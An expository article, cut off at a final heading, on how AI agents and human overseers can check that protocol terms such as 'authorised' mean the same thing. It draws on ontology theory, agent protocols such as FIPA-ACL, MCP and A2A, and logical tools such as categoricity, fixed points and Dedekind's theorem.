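# How AI agents and human overseers establish that shared protocol terms refer to the same structures

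## What it means for two parties to share a term

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. They call tools, make decisions and send one another messages, and most now run on large language models. Agents that work together, and the people who oversee them, follow a protocol, which is a set of rules about what the parties may send and what must happen next. If two parties mean different things by a protocol term such as "authorised" or "high-risk", both can follow the same rule exactly and still do incompatible things. Many of the methods for finding out whether two parties mean the same thing come from logicians, philosophers of language and database designers, who were working on the problem long before AI agents existed.

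*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), which tests pairs of agents on shared cases, describes a simple mismatch. One agent sets policy and tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent counts any case that raises a concern as high-risk, while the executing agent counts only the severe ones, so cases that the policy agent wanted to see never reach it. If the two readings were swapped, the policy agent would be overwhelmed with routine cases. The mismatch triggers no error, because every message was well formed and the executing agent flagged everything it considered high-risk. The two agents may even have started as copies of one AI model. Fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), a different system prompt (the standing instructions an agent runs under) or a separate update can each change what a word covers.

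### Terms, structures and extensions

The running example is an invented department in which a human overseer, O, works with four AI agents, A, B, C and D. One party "delegates to" another when it passes a task to that party. Currently, O delegates to A, A delegates to B, and C delegates to D, but nobody delegates to C. By "authorised", O means reachable from O by a finite chain of delegations. So A and B are authorised. D has received a task but is not authorised, because the chain that leads to it starts at C. The protocol also includes "ranks above", which orders the levels of approval that a decision may need, and "high-risk", which applies to cases.

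A *term* is a word or symbol in a protocol that is meant to pick out an object, a property or a relation. The department's four terms make up its *vocabulary*. In computer science, an *ontology* adds written definitions and axioms to a vocabulary. Axioms are statements about the terms, and the parties accept these statements without proof. One example is "If one level ranks above another, the second does not rank above the first."

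A *structure* is a set of things together with the properties and relations that the terms stand for. One example consists of the five parties, the three delegations among them and the property that A and B share. Logicians call a structure in which the axioms are true a *model* of the axioms, a sense unrelated to AI models. The *extension* of a term is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "authorised" is {A, B}, and the extension of "delegates to" is the set of pairs {(O, A), (A, B), (C, D)}.

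A second department might have an overseer P and agents K, L, M and N, where P delegates to K, K to L, and M to N, and only K and L are authorised. We can match O with P, A with K, B with L, C with M and D with N. One party then delegates to another exactly when its partner delegates to the other's partner, and a party is authorised exactly when its partner is. A one-to-one matching that preserves every property and relation in the vocabulary is an *isomorphism*. Although the departments have no members in common, every statement that uses only "delegates to" and "authorised" is either true of both or false of both.

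A term's extension, the set of things it applies to in a given situation, does not fully capture its meaning. Nicola Guarino, an Italian researcher who helped found the study of ontologies in computer science, made this point in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (1998). He objected to an AI textbook that had treated the relations in a person's conception of a domain as plain sets of pairs. Such a set records only how things stand at one moment, such as which block lies on which. Someone who knows the meaning of "above" can tell which blocks lie above which in any arrangement. Guarino therefore represented a meaning as a function from possible situations to extensions. If W is the set of possible situations and X is the set of things, a relation between two things is a function ρ: W → P(X × X), where P(X × X) contains every set of pairs formed from X.

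The department shows why this matters for checking. Take an agent that reads "authorised" as "has received a task from somebody". On the day before C delegated to D, that reading and the overseer's had the same extension, {A, B}. A check on that day would have found nothing wrong. The functions behind the two readings were different all along, and the difference surfaced when C acted. (Guarino conceded that even the functions are too coarse for some purposes: "triangle" and "trilateral" apply to the same figures in every possible situation, so his account treats them as one meaning.)

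### Four degrees of sharing

Two parties can share a term to four different degrees:

1. They use the same word.
2. They accept the same axioms for it.
3. The structures they have in mind are isomorphic.
4. They mean the same things in the world.

None of these secures the next one down the list.

*Ontology, Ontologies and the “I” of FAIR* (Guizzardi, 2020), an article on making scientific data reusable, illustrates the gap between words and axioms with two imagined systems that record organ transplants. Both use the word "Person". In one system, a person is a person for as long as he or she exists. The other treats being a person as a phase in the life of a human being, which could end if, for example, someone lost all cognitive capacities and the law stopped counting them as a person. The systems differ more over "Transplant", which one applies to individual operations, each at a time and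 place, and the other to types of operation. Counting transplants would therefore give the number of surgeries in one system and the number of types of operation in the other.

Accepting the same axioms does not guarantee that the parties share a structure either. Suppose everyone in the department accepts three statements about "authorised": whoever O delegates to is authorised, whoever an authorised party delegates to is authorised, and whoever is authorised has received a task from somebody. All three are true on the overseer's reading, where A and B are authorised, and on the looser reading, where D is authorised as well. The two structures are not isomorphic, because one has two authorised members and the other has three. Even the obvious repair, a recursive definition that builds up the authorised parties step by step from O, does not settle which structure the term refers to.

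Two parties whose structures are isomorphic can still disagree about which level "ranks above" which. For example, an overseer and an agent might agree that there are exactly three levels of approval and that "ranks above" puts them in a strict order. The overseer puts level 3 at the top, while the agent, trained on help-desk tickets where priority 1 is the most urgent, puts level 1 at the top. The two orders are isomorphic because 3 can be matched with 1, 2 with 2 and 1 with 3. Every general statement about ranking that the overseer accepts, such as "some level ranks above all the others", is therefore true for the agent too. Yet a payment that needs the highest approval will go through on what the overseer regards as the lowest. If the vocabulary had names for the individual levels, the sentence "3 ranks above 1" would expose the difference, but no sentence can do so using "ranks above"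 alone.

Much of the confusion on this point comes from the word "semantics". Logicians and most computer scientists give a language a semantics by mapping its symbols to sets in a mathematical structure. In *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation*, Guizzardi and Guarino (2023) contrasted this with "real-world semantics", which maps symbols to the things people use them to talk about. They illustrated the difference with a Tom Gauld cartoon about pigs who overhear a farmer's words. A pig could map "ham", "bacon" and "sausages" to three sets without understanding that the words signal danger, because it would also need to know that ham comes from pigs and that it is a pig itself.

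Zaccarini and Masolo, in *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies* (2025), stated the general result that parties can agree on which sentences are true and still connect those sentences with quite different states of affairs, even with different sets of objects. They inferred that sharing an ontology does not guarantee a shared interpretation of the world, and that assuming one risks serious mistakes that are hard to detect. The inference depends on the view that words get their meaning at least partly from things outside language. As they acknowledged, it would not persuade inferentialists, who hold that a word's meaning consists entirely in the inferences it licenses. This objection carries little weight for protocols, because an overseer cares whether a payment actually leaves the account.

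Parties can also use different words for the same concept. Guarino's slides for a terminology workshop, *Ontology and Terminology* (2006), give the example of "apple" and the Italian "mela".

Information can pass between parties who disagree about what exists, so one may also doubt that they need to share meanings at all. Zaccarini and Masolo imagined a man who believes in the Greek gods and announces that Zeus is in a bad mood whenever rain is coming. His companion believes in no gods and takes the world to be a simulation, but soon learns to treat the announcement as a sign of rain. The companion can check the announcement by watching the sky, but an overseer who delegates a decision about a case has often delegated observing the case too, and so cannot check the agent's terms in the same way.

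### False agreement

Guarino's account explains exactly how two parties can seem to agree when they do not. Of all the structures that could interpret a given language, some fit what a party has in mind. Guarino called these the party's *intended models*. The party writes axioms to rule out the rest, but the axioms rarely succeed completely, so the structures that satisfy them include the intended models and others the party never meant.

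Now take two parties with the same language. Write I₁ and I₂ for their sets of intended models, and M₁ and M₂ for the larger sets that their axioms admit. Guarino argued that the parties can agree only if I₁ and I₂ overlap, and he called this a necessary condition, which leaves open whether it is enough. The trouble is that nobody can inspect I₁ and I₂ directly. Anyone who compares the written ontologies compares M₁ with M₂, and these may overlap when I₁ and I₂ have nothing in common:

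M₁ ∩ M₂ ≠ ∅ although I₁ ∩ I₂ = ∅

If M₁ and M₂ overlap, some structure satisfies both sets of axioms. A program that merges the two ontologies and searches for a contradiction will therefore find none, so the ontologies pass the consistency check, which is the easiest check for engineers to run.

The 1998 paper includes the diagram but doesn't name the problem. Guarino's 2006 slides label the overlap the "area of false agreement", and Guizzardi, who credited the idea to the earlier paper, called it the False Agreement problem. He remarked that open disagreement between two systems need not do harm, but a mistaken belief that they agree can do a great deal. People who exchange medical records still use the term. Health-RI's *Semantic Interoperability Overview* uses it for systems that look compatible but interpret the same data differently.

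A later talk, *Computational Ontologies and their Logical Models* (Guarino, 2021), gives the example of two agents that use the word "service" differently. One means a commitment, such as a town's undertaking to collect rubbish, while the other means the act of collecting it. If both ontologies have few axioms, many structures satisfy both, but none of them is what both agents intend. Adding axioms reduces this false agreement. For example, the axiom "A service can exist before anyone has done anything" fits a commitment but not an action, so an agent that means the action would have to reject it, revealing the disagreement.

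In the department, the intended models partly overlap. As long as nobody outside O's chain delegates anything, the same situation fits both the strict and the loose reading of "authorised", and the parties agree about such situations. This makes the mismatch harder to find than a total one, since months of ordinary work may produce no case like D.

Writing more axioms takes effort, and a rich ontology is slower to reason with. Many widely used vocabularies, including schema.org, which websites use to label their content, have few axioms by design so that more people can adopt them. Guarino objected in 2021 that such vocabularies serve people who already agree on what the words mean but cannot bring about agreement among those who do not.

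Adding axioms also cannot make up for a vocabulary too poor to record a distinction. Guarino described a language with the single relation "on" and a domain of three blocks. Its two axioms say that no two blocks are each on the other, and that if one block is on another, no third block lies between them. These axioms exclude every unintended structure, but the language still cannot distinguish some scenes that should count as examples from scenes that should not. His 1998 paper had already pointed to a remedy, which is to add the blocks' locations and derive "on" from them. The department's vocabulary has the same weakness. Because "delegates to" carries no date, a task that O withdrew last week and one still in force look the same in every structure the vocabulary can describe.

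### Why overseers need more than agreement among agents

Suppose that A and B both interpret "authorised" more loosely than the overseer intended. D asks B for a customer's file. B judges that D is authorised, A confirms it, and B hands the file over. Comparing A's judgments with B's, on this case or a thousand others, would show perfect agreement but would not reveal the misunderstanding, because neither interpretation is checked against the overseer's.

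Agents could reach such a state through a procedure meant to repair a disagreement. Schoenegger and colleagues sketched a procedure in which the agent with more recorded decisions about a disputed term sets the standard and the other adopts its reading. They presented it as a simple rule of thumb, and their proposal keeps the agents' verdicts in a public record that third parties can inspect. But the rule favours the agent with the longer record even if its reading differs from what the policy's author meant.

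Guizzardi held that machines only mediate between people, so when two systems exchange data, the exchange must preserve what the people at either end mean. He allowed a possible exception for "strong" AI, and some would now include capable agents in it. Whether or not they qualify, an overseer who is responsible for what the agents do has to know what "authorised" permits, and two agents can agree on that without the overseer knowing it.

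Checking one agent against the overseer and then the other agents against that one takes less effort than checking each against the overseer, and it works if the match is exact. Guizzardi and Guarino pointed out that if overseer O means what agent A means, and A means what agent B means, then O means what B means. This does not hold for near matches. If O and A give opposite answers on 5 per cent of a set of cases, and A and B do so on a different 5 per cent, O and B can differ on 10 per cent, and each further agent in the chain can add more disagreement.

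Overseers may not have settled what they mean by a term. For example, O may never have considered whether B is still authorised if O withdraws a task from A after A has passed part of it to B. O has to decide such a case before anyone can ask whether the agents share O's meaning, so a comparison that turns one up does not show a fault in B.

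## What agent protocols settle about meaning and what they leave open

Once an overseer has decided what a term covers, they have to convey the decision to the agents in messages. Software can check more of a message in some protocols than in others before a language model has to interpret it. Suppose that on Monday 5 October 2026, A asks B to book a flight to New York for next Tuesday, and that B may book only for authorised parties. The request looks quite different in different protocols.

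### Speech acts and the ontology field

The best-known agent languages from before large language models are KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which dates from the early 1990s, and its successor FIPA-ACL, the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, trace FIPA-ACL to speech-act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by speaking, such as ordering or promising. A message in either language opens with a *performative*, a word for the kind of act it performs. KQML has "ask" and "tell", and FIPA-ACL has "request", "inform" and "propose". In slightly simplified FIPA-ACL, A's request looks like this:

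```
(request
  :sender    A
  :receiver  B
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  travel
  :content   "((action B (book-flight new-york 2026-10-13)))")
```

A parser can confirm that "request" is a permitted performative, that the message is for B, and that the content follows the grammar of the content language, fipa-sl. The ontology field gives only the name of the vocabulary that "book-flight" and "new-york" come from. If A's copy of "travel" defines a booking as a paid ticket and B's copy defines it as a seat on hold, both agents recognise the name and neither reports an error. If B instead uses an ontology called "trips", the name "travel" doesn't help B work out which of its own terms corresponds to "book-flight".

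*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) concludes that FIPA-ACL identified the problem of shared meaning but did not solve it. FIPA drafted a separate ontology service that included translation between ontologies, but the draft never got past experimental status.

### Private beliefs and public commitments

FIPA did give its performatives an exact semantics, in terms of what the agents believe. Suppose B replies with an "inform" message whose content is p, "the flight is booked". B complies with the standard only if

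Bel_B(p) ∧ ¬Bel_B(Bif_A(p) ∨ Uif_A(p))

Here Bel_B(p) means that B believes p, Bif_A(p) means that A believes either p or its negation, and Uif_A(p) means that A is unsure but leans one way. To inform A that the flight is booked, B must believe that it is and must not believe that A already has a view about it. These conditions define what is required to inform another agent of something, but the meaning of "booked" still has to come from the ontology.

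Michael Wooldridge argued in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that a semantics is little use as a standard unless an independent observer can tell whether an agent follows it. If the semantics defines a message in terms of the sender's beliefs, the observer would have to establish what the sender believed when it sent the message. Nobody had a general way to tell which internal states of an ordinary program count as beliefs, even with access to its source code.

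Munindar Singh, an American computer scientist, drew a different lesson the same year in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*. He wanted the meaning of a message to consist in its public consequences, above all in the commitments that one agent takes on towards another. In the notation that he and his colleagues later used, B's acceptance of the request creates

C(B, A, O approves, the flight is booked)

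which reads: B is committed to A that, if O approves, the flight will be booked. O's approval makes the commitment unconditional, and the booking discharges it. An auditor who has the messages and knows what happened can tell whether B kept the commitment, without any theory of B's beliefs.

The auditor still needs to know what counts as "booked". If B holds a seat without paying for it, B will consider the commitment met and A will consider it broken. A public record of commitments gives the two agents and their overseer a specific commitment to argue over, but it doesn't settle whether B met it.

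### What a schema validates

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools and data. The project released the current version on 28 July 2026 and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a program called a server publishes a list of tools. The *Tools* part of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires each tool to have a name and an input schema, which lists the fields a call may contain and their types. The tool's description is free text for the language model to read.

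If B reaches an airline through such a tool, its call might contain the following parts:

| Part of the call | What software can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| `book_flight` | The server offers a tool with this name | Whether booking means paying or only holding a seat |
| `destination: "New York"` | The value is text | Which airport |
| `date: "2026-10-13"` | The value has the form of a date | Whether A meant 13 October or the very next day |
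| `authorised: true` | The value is true or false | Whose reading of "authorised" B applied |

An example in the specification has the same gap. A weather tool must return a temperature as a number, but the unit, Celsius, appears only in a free-text description. A server that returned a Fahrenheit reading of 72 would pass validation.

Designers can tighten a schema, for example by restricting the destination to a list of airport codes. According to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026), they can now use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, the standard in which they write these rules. A schema could then require an approval number whenever the cabin is business class. But with a list of airport codes, the model that fills in the field still has to turn "New York" into JFK, LaGuardia or Newark. Listing the permitted values also doesn't clarify what `authorised`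 means, since that field already has only two.

A server that needs more information can return a result marked "input required" with a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. This would catch the missing airport if the server's developer had foreseen the problem. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show that person the inputs first. O would then see "authorised: true" on the screen and could approve the call without learning that B had applied the looser reading.

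The MCP specification also has its own use for "authorization", which concerns the credentials that accompany a request. A server may show a caller only the tools that those credentials permit. D might hold valid credentials and so be authorised in MCP's sense but unauthorised in O's. A language model that reads both the protocol's messages and the department's policy would then see the same word applied to different cases in each.

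Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 for agents that pass work to one another. Its maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project that August. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that states who it is, how to reach it and what skills it offers. According to the Lossless Group's notes on the format, the fields for a skill include an identifier, name, description, tags, examples, and the kinds of input and output it takes. The inputs must be valid media types, such as plain text in the sample card in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*. One agent can therefore verify that another accepts plain text and has a skill called "book flight", but it then sends a sentence that the other agent's model has to interpret.

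A2A turns the request into a task with its own identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". Both agents can tell from the identifier which task they are discussing. "Completed" records B's own judgment that it has done what A asked. The A2A specification also lets agents work together without revealing their internal thoughts or plans. This suits companies that want to keep their systems private, but it means a partner cannot apply a rule like FIPA's, which depends on the sender's beliefs.

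### Links to public vocabularies

Eclipse LMOS (Language Model Operating System) goes further. It builds on a web standard for describing devices and uses JSON-LD, a data format in which short words stand for full web identifiers. Its *agent description* format requires a `@context` field, which points to the vocabularies that supply those identifiers, including version 1 of the project's own.

For the flight, A and B could both link to schema.org, which has separate identifiers for a confirmed reservation and a reservation on hold. B can then report which of the two it has made. Links also expose some mismatches hidden by identical spelling. If A's "service" expands to one identifier and B's to another, software can detect the difference.

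When the identifiers match, both parties have the same word and perhaps the same short definition, but they can still believe they agree while meaning different things. What O means by "authorised" is not in any public vocabulary, so the department would have to publish its own. In practice, agents may rely mostly on natural language anyway. Eclipse LMOS's example weather agent links to four vocabularies, but its only action takes a question and returns an answer, both in ordinary language.

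### A separate layer for negotiating context

In November 2025, Fleming and colleagues at Cisco proposed a separate protocol layer for agreeing on what terms mean. Their lower layer handles the form of messages and their performatives, much as existing protocols do. In the "semantic layer" above it, agents agree on a context before they begin work. One agent lists the contexts it supports, each a machine-readable definition with a version number. The other selects one that they share, and the first agent locks it.

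In one example, the context "travel v2.1" requires a flight booking to have an origin code, a destination code and a date. The layer fills in what it can from agent A's request. "New York" fits more than one code, so the layer sends a query about that field alone. If the agents meet a concept that the context doesn't define, they negotiate a meaning and can add it to the context.

A revised version of the paper reports tests with two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Gemma, on two datasets. AmbigNQ consists of general-knowledge questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The other dataset consists of flight requests, 57 of them ambiguous because they did not specify the airline. The researchers compared three procedures: guessing, letting the model decide whether to ask a question in its own words, and using the semantic layer. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous items that each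 procedure got right.

| Data and model | Guessing | Asking freely | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, Claude Sonnet | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| AmbigNQ, Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| Flights, Claude Sonnet | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| Flights, Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |

The paper's main comparison is with guessing, over which the layer gained 13 to 72 points. Free questioning is a stronger baseline, and the layer gained 5 to 13 points over it. On the ambiguous flight requests, the layer also used one model call per item, while free questioning used about three.

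Fleming and colleagues then hid the list of possible answers from the layer but kept its question-and-answer routine. Sonnet's accuracy on a sample of AmbigNQ fell from 51 to 35 per cent, barely above guessing. Its accuracy on flights stayed at 72 per cent, because a model can notice that nobody has named an airline without seeing a list of airlines. So the shared definitions helped with the general questions, while the accuracy on flights came from the routine of asking about each unresolved field.

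The program that answered the questions always knew the right answer, which no real partner would. Each test ran once, with no check of statistical significance. More basically, the layer sends a query only when it detects that something is missing or ambiguous. If A and B lock a context in which `authorised` is a true-or-false field, and each confidently fills it in according to its own interpretation, no query is sent. The tests measured how well an agent recovers a detail from someone who knows it, and included no cases of this kind.

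### What the surveys of 2026 found

In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) rated 18 protocols on how far they support delivery, message format and shared meaning. Support for delivery and format was generally good, but support for meaning was sparse and uneven. They assessed meaning by looking for ways to clarify a request, keep a shared context and verify an interpretation. MCP scored zero on all three. A2A did better, because an agent that receives an ambiguous request can ask about it before acting. When a protocol lacks these mechanisms, developers build them into prompts, wrappers and custom code, so the mechanisms differ from one system to the next.

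The ratings come mainly from specifications and stated design goals, so they don't measure how well any of the mechanisms work. MCP's score for clarification also seems harsh, since servers could already request missing input before the July version reworked the procedure. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols along five dimensions, none of which was meaning. They noted, however, that the protocols mostly lack ways to enforce policy, and policies are where words like "authorised" and "high-risk" take effect.

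In PXP (Predict and Explain), one of the protocols that Yuan and colleagues rated highest, a person and a language model exchange predictions with explanations. Every reply must carry a tag that shows how its sender responded to the previous message, such as by agreeing with it, revising a view because of it or rejecting it. The overseer therefore takes part in the exchange, which most agent protocols don't provide for.

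Agora, from researchers at Oxford, comes close to offering what Fleming and colleagues said no current protocol did. Its agents negotiate in natural language and record the result in a Protocol Document. Later messages cite the document by its hash, a short code computed from its text, so both parties can be sure they have the same wording. Once a kind of request becomes frequent, an agent's language model writes a program to handle it, so the model no longer has to read each message. If the model misread the document, the program will repeat the mistake every time, but an overseer can inspect and test the program.

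### Choosing between language, schemas and ontologies

Natural language lets A and B start work at once and discuss things that nobody foresaw. But each later clarification requires another run of a language model, and A or B may interpret the same sentence differently the next day.

Fixed schemas need few resources to run and are easy for a new agent to adopt, but someone has to anticipate every field, and organisations with different schemas have to build and maintain adapters between them. Formal ontologies let software detect contradictions that a schema would miss, but experts have to write and maintain them, and every party has to adopt them. Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited use of KQML, FIPA-ACL and the web-based ontologies that followed to these burdens.

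Sander and colleagues doubt that one protocol can maximise versatility, efficiency and portability at once, and expect a stack of specialised protocols instead. A designer can also make this trade-off separately for each term. In the flight request, a schema is enough for the date once A has settled which Tuesday it means, and ordinary language will do for a remark about legroom. "Authorised" decides whether B may act at all, so it may justify the effort of building an ontology. A reasoning program could then use the delegation records and the three statements the department accepted earlier to prove that A is authorised. It could not prove that D isn't authorised, because those statements are also true on the looser reading of the term.

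## Writing axioms that only one structure satisfies

To prove that D isn't authorised, the department needs axioms that rule out the looser reading. Logicians call axioms *categorical* if all the structures that satisfy them are isomorphic. If O and an agent each have in mind a structure that satisfies the same categorical axioms, the two structures are isomorphic.

Not every term needs such axioms. "Delegates to" has to fit whatever delegations happen this week, so O wants its axioms to admit many structures. In *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh (2016) draw the same distinction between arithmetic, which is meant to describe one structure, and group theory, which is useful because it applies to many. "Ranks above" is closer to arithmetic, since the department has a single order of approval levels and expects everyone to follow it.

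### Listing the structures

For a small finite structure, we can test for categoricity by listing every structure that satisfies the axioms. Take three approval levels and two axioms for "ranks above":

- No level ranks above itself.
- If x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x ranks above z.

Mathematicians call a relation that obeys both axioms a strict partial order. Three levels form nine ordered pairs (counting each level paired with itself), and each pair may or may not belong to the relation, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations to consider. Only 19 of them obey the axioms, and many of those differ only in which level occupies which position. If we count isomorphic relations once, five structures remain:

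| Structure | Versions with levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| No level ranks above any other | 1 |
| One level ranks above one other, and the remaining level is unranked | 6 |
| One level ranks above two that are unranked against each other | 3 |
| Two levels, unranked against each other, both rank above the remaining one | 3 |
| All three levels stand in a line | 6 |

An overseer who wrote the two axioms with a line in mind has also allowed four other structures. For example, an agent can accept both axioms while believing that legal approval and financial approval both rank above routine approval but that neither ranks above the other. Nobody will notice the mismatch until somebody asks whether legal can overrule finance. Adding the axiom "Of any two different levels, one ranks above the other" leaves only the six versions of the line, which are all isomorphic. The axioms are now categorical,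 as long as they also fix the number of levels at three. Otherwise a line of four would satisfy them too.

Programs called model finders, such as Mace4 and the Alloy Analyzer, automate this search. The program can represent each of the nine pairs by a yes-or-no variable and turn each axiom into constraints on those variables. A constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. To test for categoricity, we have the solver find one structure, exclude that structure and all its relabelled versions, and search again until it finds no more. The solver finds five structures with the two original axioms and only one with the added axiom. An engineer can show each unexpected structure to the overseer, who can say whether they meant to allow it.

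The search covers only structures of the size we specify, and the number of candidates grows quickly with that size. A single relation among seven parties has 2⁴⁹ candidates, about 563 trillion. Good solvers avoid checking most of them by abandoning a partial assignment as soon as it breaks an axiom and by skipping relabelled copies.

In principle, we can always write categorical axioms for a finite structure with a finite vocabulary by stating exactly how many things there are and listing which relations hold among them. But such a list describes the department on one day, and a policy has to keep working when people change who delegates to whom. For "authorised", a narrower test is therefore more useful, which is whether the axioms leave only one possible extension once everyone agrees on the delegations.

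### Symmetry

Categorical axioms can still leave a role within the structure undefined. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe take turns approving urgent requests, and the vocabulary contains only "hands over to". The axioms require exactly three people, each of whom hands over to exactly one other person and takes over from exactly one. Two rotas satisfy these axioms, one running Ana, Ben, Chloe and the other Ana, Chloe, Ben. Both are circles, so they are isomorphic and the axioms are categorical.

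If everyone moves one place round the circle, so that Ana takes Ben's place, Ben takes Chloe's and Chloe takes Ana's, every handover is preserved. An isomorphism from a structure to itself, like this rotation, is called an *automorphism* or symmetry. Any description that uses only "hands over to" and fits Ana must therefore also fit Ben and Chloe, so it can't pick out who is "first on the rota". Two parties could agree on the whole circle and still send Monday's first request to different people.

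The only symmetry of three levels ranked in a line is the trivial one, which leaves every level in place. "The highest level" is defined as the level that ranks above all the others, but an overseer and an agent who order the levels in opposite directions will apply the term to different levels.

The number of labelled versions of a structure on n things is n! divided by the number of its symmetries, so fewer versions mean more symmetry. The line of three has one symmetry, the trivial one, and so 6 ÷ 1 = 6 versions. The circle has three symmetries, including the trivial one, and so 6 ÷ 3 = 2. A designer can break the circle's symmetry by adding a name for whoever starts, but the parties then have to attach that name to the same person. The philosopher Hilary Putnam based a general argument about reference on reshufflings of this kind.

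### Two readings of one definition

Under the recursive definition of "authorised", O is authorised, and anyone else is authorised exactly when someone authorised delegates to them. Counting O as authorised is convenient because every chain starts there. In the original department, the definition correctly excludes C, because nobody delegates to C, and therefore also excludes D.

Now let two new agents, E and F, delegate only to each other, and leave A to D aside. The extension {O} satisfies the definition, because neither E nor F receives a task from anyone in the set. But {O, E, F} satisfies it too, because E and F are both in the set and each receives a task from the other. A model finder can find this problem if we give it two copies of "authorised", require both to obey the definition, and have it search for a case in which they differ.

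For example, E might ask B for a customer's file. B asks who authorised E and is told F, then asks who authorised F and is told E. An agent that checks only whether each party has an authorised delegator will find nothing wrong, however many times it repeats the check.

We can see where the two readings come from by writing the definition as an operation on sets:

Γ(X) = {O} ∪ {y : some x in X delegates to y}

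The definition holds exactly when the set X of authorised parties satisfies X = Γ(X). Such a set is a *fixed point* of Γ. In the department with all seven parties, we can reach a fixed point from either direction:

- Starting with nobody, repeated application of Γ gives {O}, then {O, A}, then {O, A, B}, where it stops.
- Starting with everybody, Γ removes C, then D, and stops at {O, A, B, E, F}.

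The set {O, A, B} is the *least fixed point*, which every other fixed point contains, and {O, A, B, E, F} is the greatest. Two agents can both follow the definition correctly and reach different sets. An agent that grants access only after tracing a chain from O reaches the smaller set, while an agent that starts with a list of everyone and removes those without an authorised delegator reaches the larger one.

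If we require the *smallest* set that satisfies the definition, E and F drop out. Such a set always exists. Some sets contain O and, for each member, everyone to whom that member delegates. The parties common to all these sets form a set of the same kind, which is contained in each of the others. It consists of exactly the parties that a finite chain of delegations from O reaches, which is what O meant. The delegations therefore determine the extension.

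Banning delegation loops would also work in a finite department, because tracing an authorised party's delegators back would eventually lead to O. But a ban would stop B from handing part of a task back to A, which may be reasonable.

Datalog, a rule language for databases, has the requirement of minimality built into it. The department's policy takes two lines:

```
authorised(o).
authorised(Y) :- authorised(X), delegates(X, Y).
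```

The second line means that Y is authorised if some authorised X delegates to Y. A Datalog program derives everything that follows from the recorded delegations and treats the rest as false, so it rejects D, E and F. A general theorem prover that reads the same two lines as ordinary axioms cannot reject D, since the lines are also true if everyone is authorised. Two agents can therefore load the same rules into different software and disagree about D. Datalog can still give wrong answers if the records are incomplete. For example, if the log omits O's delegation to A, the program will reject both A and B.

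Programmers who specify data types get a similar result from an *initial-algebra specification*. They list the operations that build the elements of a type and any equations between the results. The intended structure contains only what the operations can build, and it treats two results as equal only if the equations require it. The department could specify certificates this way. O has a starting certificate, and anyone with a certificate can extend it to a party they delegate to. E could get a certificate only from F, and F only from E, so neither ever gets one.

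Any two structures that meet such a specification are isomorphic. By definition, an initial structure has exactly one structure-preserving map into each structure that obeys the specification, including itself. If two structures are both initial, each has a map into the other, and applying one map after the other gives a structure-preserving map from a structure to itself. The identity map, which leaves every element in place, also preserves structure. Since only one such map exists, the combined map must be the identity. The two original maps therefore undo each other, and the structures match one to one.

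Minimality can fail to pick out a single set if a policy contains exceptions. Suppose the rules are "E is authorised unless F is" and "F is authorised unless E is". Then {O, E} and {O, F} both satisfy the rules, and neither contains the other, so there is no smallest set. Many Datalog systems reject rules like these. Answer-set solvers, which are constraint solvers for such rules, list both solutions so the overseer can choose between them.

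### Dedekind's theorem

Some protocol terms refer to infinite sequences, such as the numbers that label entries in an audit log. We cannot list every element of an infinite structure, so we need a proof that all structures satisfying the axioms are isomorphic. Richard Dedekind gave such a proof for the natural numbers in 1888, and Maddy and Väänänen reconstruct it in modern terms in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2023).

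Dedekind considered a set N with a starting element a and a function φ that takes each element to the next. He imposed three conditions:

- Different elements have different next elements.
- The starting element a does not come next after anything.
- N is the smallest set that contains a and, for each member, the next element.

Without the condition of minimality, N could contain two extra elements, t and u, each of which comes right after the other. They would be cut off from a just as E and F are cut off from O. In a letter to a critic, Dedekind called such elements "alien intruders". He explained that he could not exclude them by requiring every element to be a finite number of steps from a, because that would use numbers to define numbers. O's original explanation of "authorised", which refers to a finite chain, also assumes the idea of a finite number.

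Minimality gives us the principle of induction: if a set contains a and the next element after each of its members, then it contains everything in N. Suppose N′, with starting element a′ and function φ′, meets the same three conditions. The proof matches N with N′ in four steps.

1. **Match opening stretches.** Match a with a′. If we have matched everything from a up to some element b, we can extend the matching by pairing φ(b) with the element that comes next after b's partner. By induction, we can match the stretch from a up to any element of N.
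2. **Combine the matchings.** Any two of these matchings agree wherever they overlap, because they start with the same pair and continue by the same rule. So each b in N has a single partner, which we can write as ψ(b).
3. **Check that N′ has nothing left over.** The partners include a′ and, for each partner, the next element. By induction in N′, they are all of N′.
4. **Check that no two elements share a partner.** Only a has the partner a′, because every other partner comes next after something. If φ(b) and φ(x) shared a partner, b and x would already have shared one, because different elements of N′ have different next elements. By induction, sharing never begins.

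The resulting one-to-one matching preserves the starting element and the "next" function, so N and N′ are isomorphic. If N′ contained t and u, the proof would fail at step 3 because no element of N would be matched with t.

According to Maddy and Väänänen, Dedekind wanted to characterise the numbers without relying on intuitions about space or time, and he succeeded. Philosophers later used his theorem for a more demanding task, explaining how people refer to one structure of numbers rather than another.

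### Why first-order axioms are not enough

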